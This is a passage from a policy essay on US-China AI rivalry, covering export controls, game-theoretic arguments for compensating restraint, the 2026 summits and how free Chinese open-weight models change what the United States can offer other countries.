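It is also unclear whether Washington would give up its controls on chips and compute. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, Rhodium Group describes a choice between making technology deals with China and strictly enforcing the controls, and expects a policy somewhere in between. That could be the worst outcome for Goldstein and Salib's plan. Leaky controls do less damage to China, so lifting them is worth less, and officials would not trade away controls they regard as permanent. Amodei would use the controls to preserve a lead, not to obtain a deal.

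China could also retaliate. In October 2025 it announced sweeping controls on exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and much electronic equipment, and it suspended them after Trump and Xi met later that month. The threat of throttling could therefore damage both economies without slowing AI much. Chinese laboratories have also come close to the frontier despite several years of chip controls. Qi cites a 2026 Stanford report that puts the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent. Benchmarks may understate the real difference, but a gap anywhere near that small means China would be giving up a great deal and would expect a lot in return.

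### Whether restraint needs a payment at all

The United States may not need to offer China benefits for restraint if restraint is already in China's interest. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier development is the rational choice for each country. The need for an offer then depends largely on whether each country would still choose restraint when unsure about the other.

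An invented example shows how compensation could make a lagging state more willing to hold back. Each state gets 4 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3, because it wins but takes dangerous risks, and the other gets 0. A state therefore does better by holding back if it thinks the chance that the other will do the same is above 67 per cent. A laggard that expects to stay second might value mutual restraint at only 3.2, so it would need to be at least 91 per cent sure that the other state will hold back. A payment worth 0.8, made if both hold back, would lower that threshold to 67 per cent.

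Compensation and inspection can therefore partly replace each other. A laggard that gains more from the deal can accept it with weaker proof that the leading state is complying. But the laggard must believe the payment will arrive, and a government that doubts the other side's restraint will probably also doubt its promise to pay. Compensation also cannot help much if a state thinks winning the race would be worth more than any agreed outcome, as Trump's post implied.

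### The autumn summits

Few observers expected the two presidents to agree on a slowdown. Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026), in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, wrote before the first meeting that neither country was ready to slow down, though they had plenty to discuss. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Xi-Trump AI Deal*, saw an opening for cooperation on the most dangerous risks. Paul Triolo, a technology policy adviser quoted by Forlini, said the governments had not even agreed on which models to test or how.

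Xi visited Washington in late September, and the White House announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). The two governments also agreed to begin a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The two leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). The dialogue would cover the technology's benefits as well as its risks (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026), so it could at least provide a place to discuss compensation.

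They met again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) reports that Trump said afterwards they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account said that AI should always remain under human control. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) reports that no written statement from the talks included that agreement.

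Neither summit limited frontier development, so the question of compensating China for accepting a limit did not arise. An incident channel is much easier to agree on because it is useful to both countries and requires little of them, and neither has to fall behind to use it.

The trade results from September look more like a bargain. According to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), each country promised better tariff treatment for $30 billion of the other's "non-sensitive goods", and China agreed to import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in 2027 and 2028. Either government can monitor these exchanges at the border and stop its own part if the other cheats, much as Russia and Ukraine could with fuel and warheads. But limiting the tariff deal to "non-sensitive" goods excludes nearly everything that would matter in a bargain over frontier AI.

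### China's offer to other countries

China also competes with the United States as a supplier. In Shanghai in July 2025, its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and the government suggested that city as its headquarters. Li complained that a few countries and companies held most of the key resources in AI. He said China was willing to share its experience and products, particularly with developing countries. Xi promoted the organisation at that autumn's summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in South Korea.

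Training is a large part of what China has offered. In September 2024 it promised to hold ten workshops and seminars on AI for developing countries by the end of 2025. These benefits are small, more like the IAEA's technical cooperation than the supply of a nuclear power station.

The proposal for the organisation did not ask members to forgo frontier AI. China would probably expect other things in return, such as customers for its technology, influence over technical standards and support for its complaints about American export controls. A poor country can provide all of these without closing a laboratory or admitting an inspector, but it may still become dependent on China. China's rare earth controls of 2025 showed that it, too, is prepared to use foreign customers' reliance on it as leverage.

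Chinese companies have made a larger difference by releasing *open-weight models*, whose weights anyone can download. In an analysis that Qi quotes, JPMorgan said that several released in the summer of 2026, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3, had come close to the American frontier and were free to download and much cheaper to run. JPMorgan thought that the United States still led in capability and that China was competing on cost, openness and distribution.

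In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), AI researcher Sebastian Raschka uses benchmark scores to estimate how far open-weight models trail the best publicly available closed models, whose makers keep the weights. He estimates that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The research group Epoch AI found a larger gap in cybersecurity, of six to seven months, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

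Neither estimate covers the stronger models that American companies have built but not released, so the gap to the true frontier is more than three months. But a three-month delay hardly matters for most work in a hospital or a tax office.

| | Chinese open-weight model | Hosted American model under a benefit-sharing agreement |
|---|---|---|
| What the recipient promises | Nothing about frontier development | To forgo it |
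| How current the model is | About three months behind the best on public sale | The newest, if the agreement includes it |
| After a quarrel with the supplier | The recipient keeps the model but may not get the next one | Access stops |
| Who can watch how it is used | Whoever runs the servers, which can be the recipient | The American supplier |
| Where it runs | On any suitable chips, which the recipient must buy or rent | On the supplier's servers |

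A downloaded model still has drawbacks. Running it for a whole country takes many chips and a lot of electricity. A government may also worry about political censorship in a Chinese model, or about hidden faults that it lacks the skill to find. And no treaty obliges Moonshot to keep giving its models away, so it can decide on commercial grounds whether to release the next one. A country that relied on free Chinese models would keep the ones it had downloaded, but it could fall behind if the releases stopped.

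### What this leaves for the United States to offer

Free models reduce what an American offer is worth to a third country. If access to the newest American models would bring a country benefits of 10 a year, and it can get 8 of them from a model it downloads, the offer adds only 2 a year. With a 10 per cent yearly risk of a cut-off and the same discounting as in the earlier illustration, the offer is worth about 14, compared with 69 for a country with no alternative.

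The same competition makes the offer safer to accept. If the United States ended the service, the country's hospitals could switch to the downloaded model, and the country would drop from 10 to 8 instead of to zero. American negotiators might want the agreement to bar Chinese models for security reasons, but that would remove this protection by leaving the recipient without a second supplier, as India was at Tarapur.

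The offer therefore has to include things a country cannot download. That rules out most of the older general models that Justen suggests sharing. Cyber defence looks like a stronger offer, because the gap there is about twice as wide and a country facing attackers who use the newest tools cannot easily wait six months. The United States could offer early fixes for flaws its best models find, or supervised access to models that are not on public sale, such as Mythos. It could also offer advanced chips, a share of AI profits or some power sharing.

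Cyber tools and chips are among the riskier benefits to share. Sharing profits is safer, but free competitors may reduce those profits by pushing down the prices American companies can charge. Competition from China therefore moves the American offer away from ordinary hosted access, which the supplier can control fairly well, and towards benefits that give the recipient more power.

A promise to forgo frontier development also achieves less than it once did, because a country that has never trained a large model can download one that was near the frontier three months earlier, retrain it and remove its safeguards. An agreement could still stop that country from advancing the frontier, but few countries could do that anyway. It would not prevent the country from acquiring dangerous capabilities unless it also covered downloaded models, and compliance with that provision would be difficult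 to verify.

Nuclear suppliers also faced competition. In the 1970s France agreed to sell reprocessing plants to Pakistan and South Korea, although American pressure eventually helped to stop both sales. The Soviet Union kept more control over its customers by supplying fuel for the reactors it built in Finland and eastern Europe and taking back the spent fuel, which is closer to offering hosted access to an AI model than to letting customers download it.

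### Whether the market makes an offer unnecessary

Some would conclude that governments need not share AI's benefits, because companies want customers abroad, prices are falling, and Chinese laboratories give away models that can do most of what the best ones can. On this view, a benefit-sharing programme would spend public money to spread a technology that is spreading anyway.

This is largely right for ordinary use in countries that can afford it. A middle-income country with reasonable data centres does not need a treaty to get a good chatbot or programming assistant, so offering one would resemble the American promise in Article IV to continue aid that was already flowing. The case is weaker for poor countries. A free model is of little use without electricity, chips and people who can adapt it to local languages, and Wiaterek and Snoeij's point that companies see such markets as unprofitable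 applies to providing these too. Poor countries may need help, but they have no frontier programme to give up, so the help would be aid rather than compensation for restraint.

Cheap access to AI products through the market also does little to persuade a capable state to stop frontier development. China and a country with no AI industry can get the same products on roughly the same terms, whether or not they race towards the frontier, so a capable state can have the products and keep its own programme. This is an advantage if the aim is only to spread AI. Market access is also less secure than it appears, as foreign users of Anthropic's models found in June.

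The argument from the market depends on Chinese companies remaining free to build and release models close to the frontier. If China agreed to forgo frontier development, the models already released would stay in circulation, but their successors would come more slowly or stop, and other countries would lose the alternative that protects them from American prices and cut-offs. A deal that compensated only China would leave those countries worse off, so they would have good reason to oppose it or ask for compensation too.
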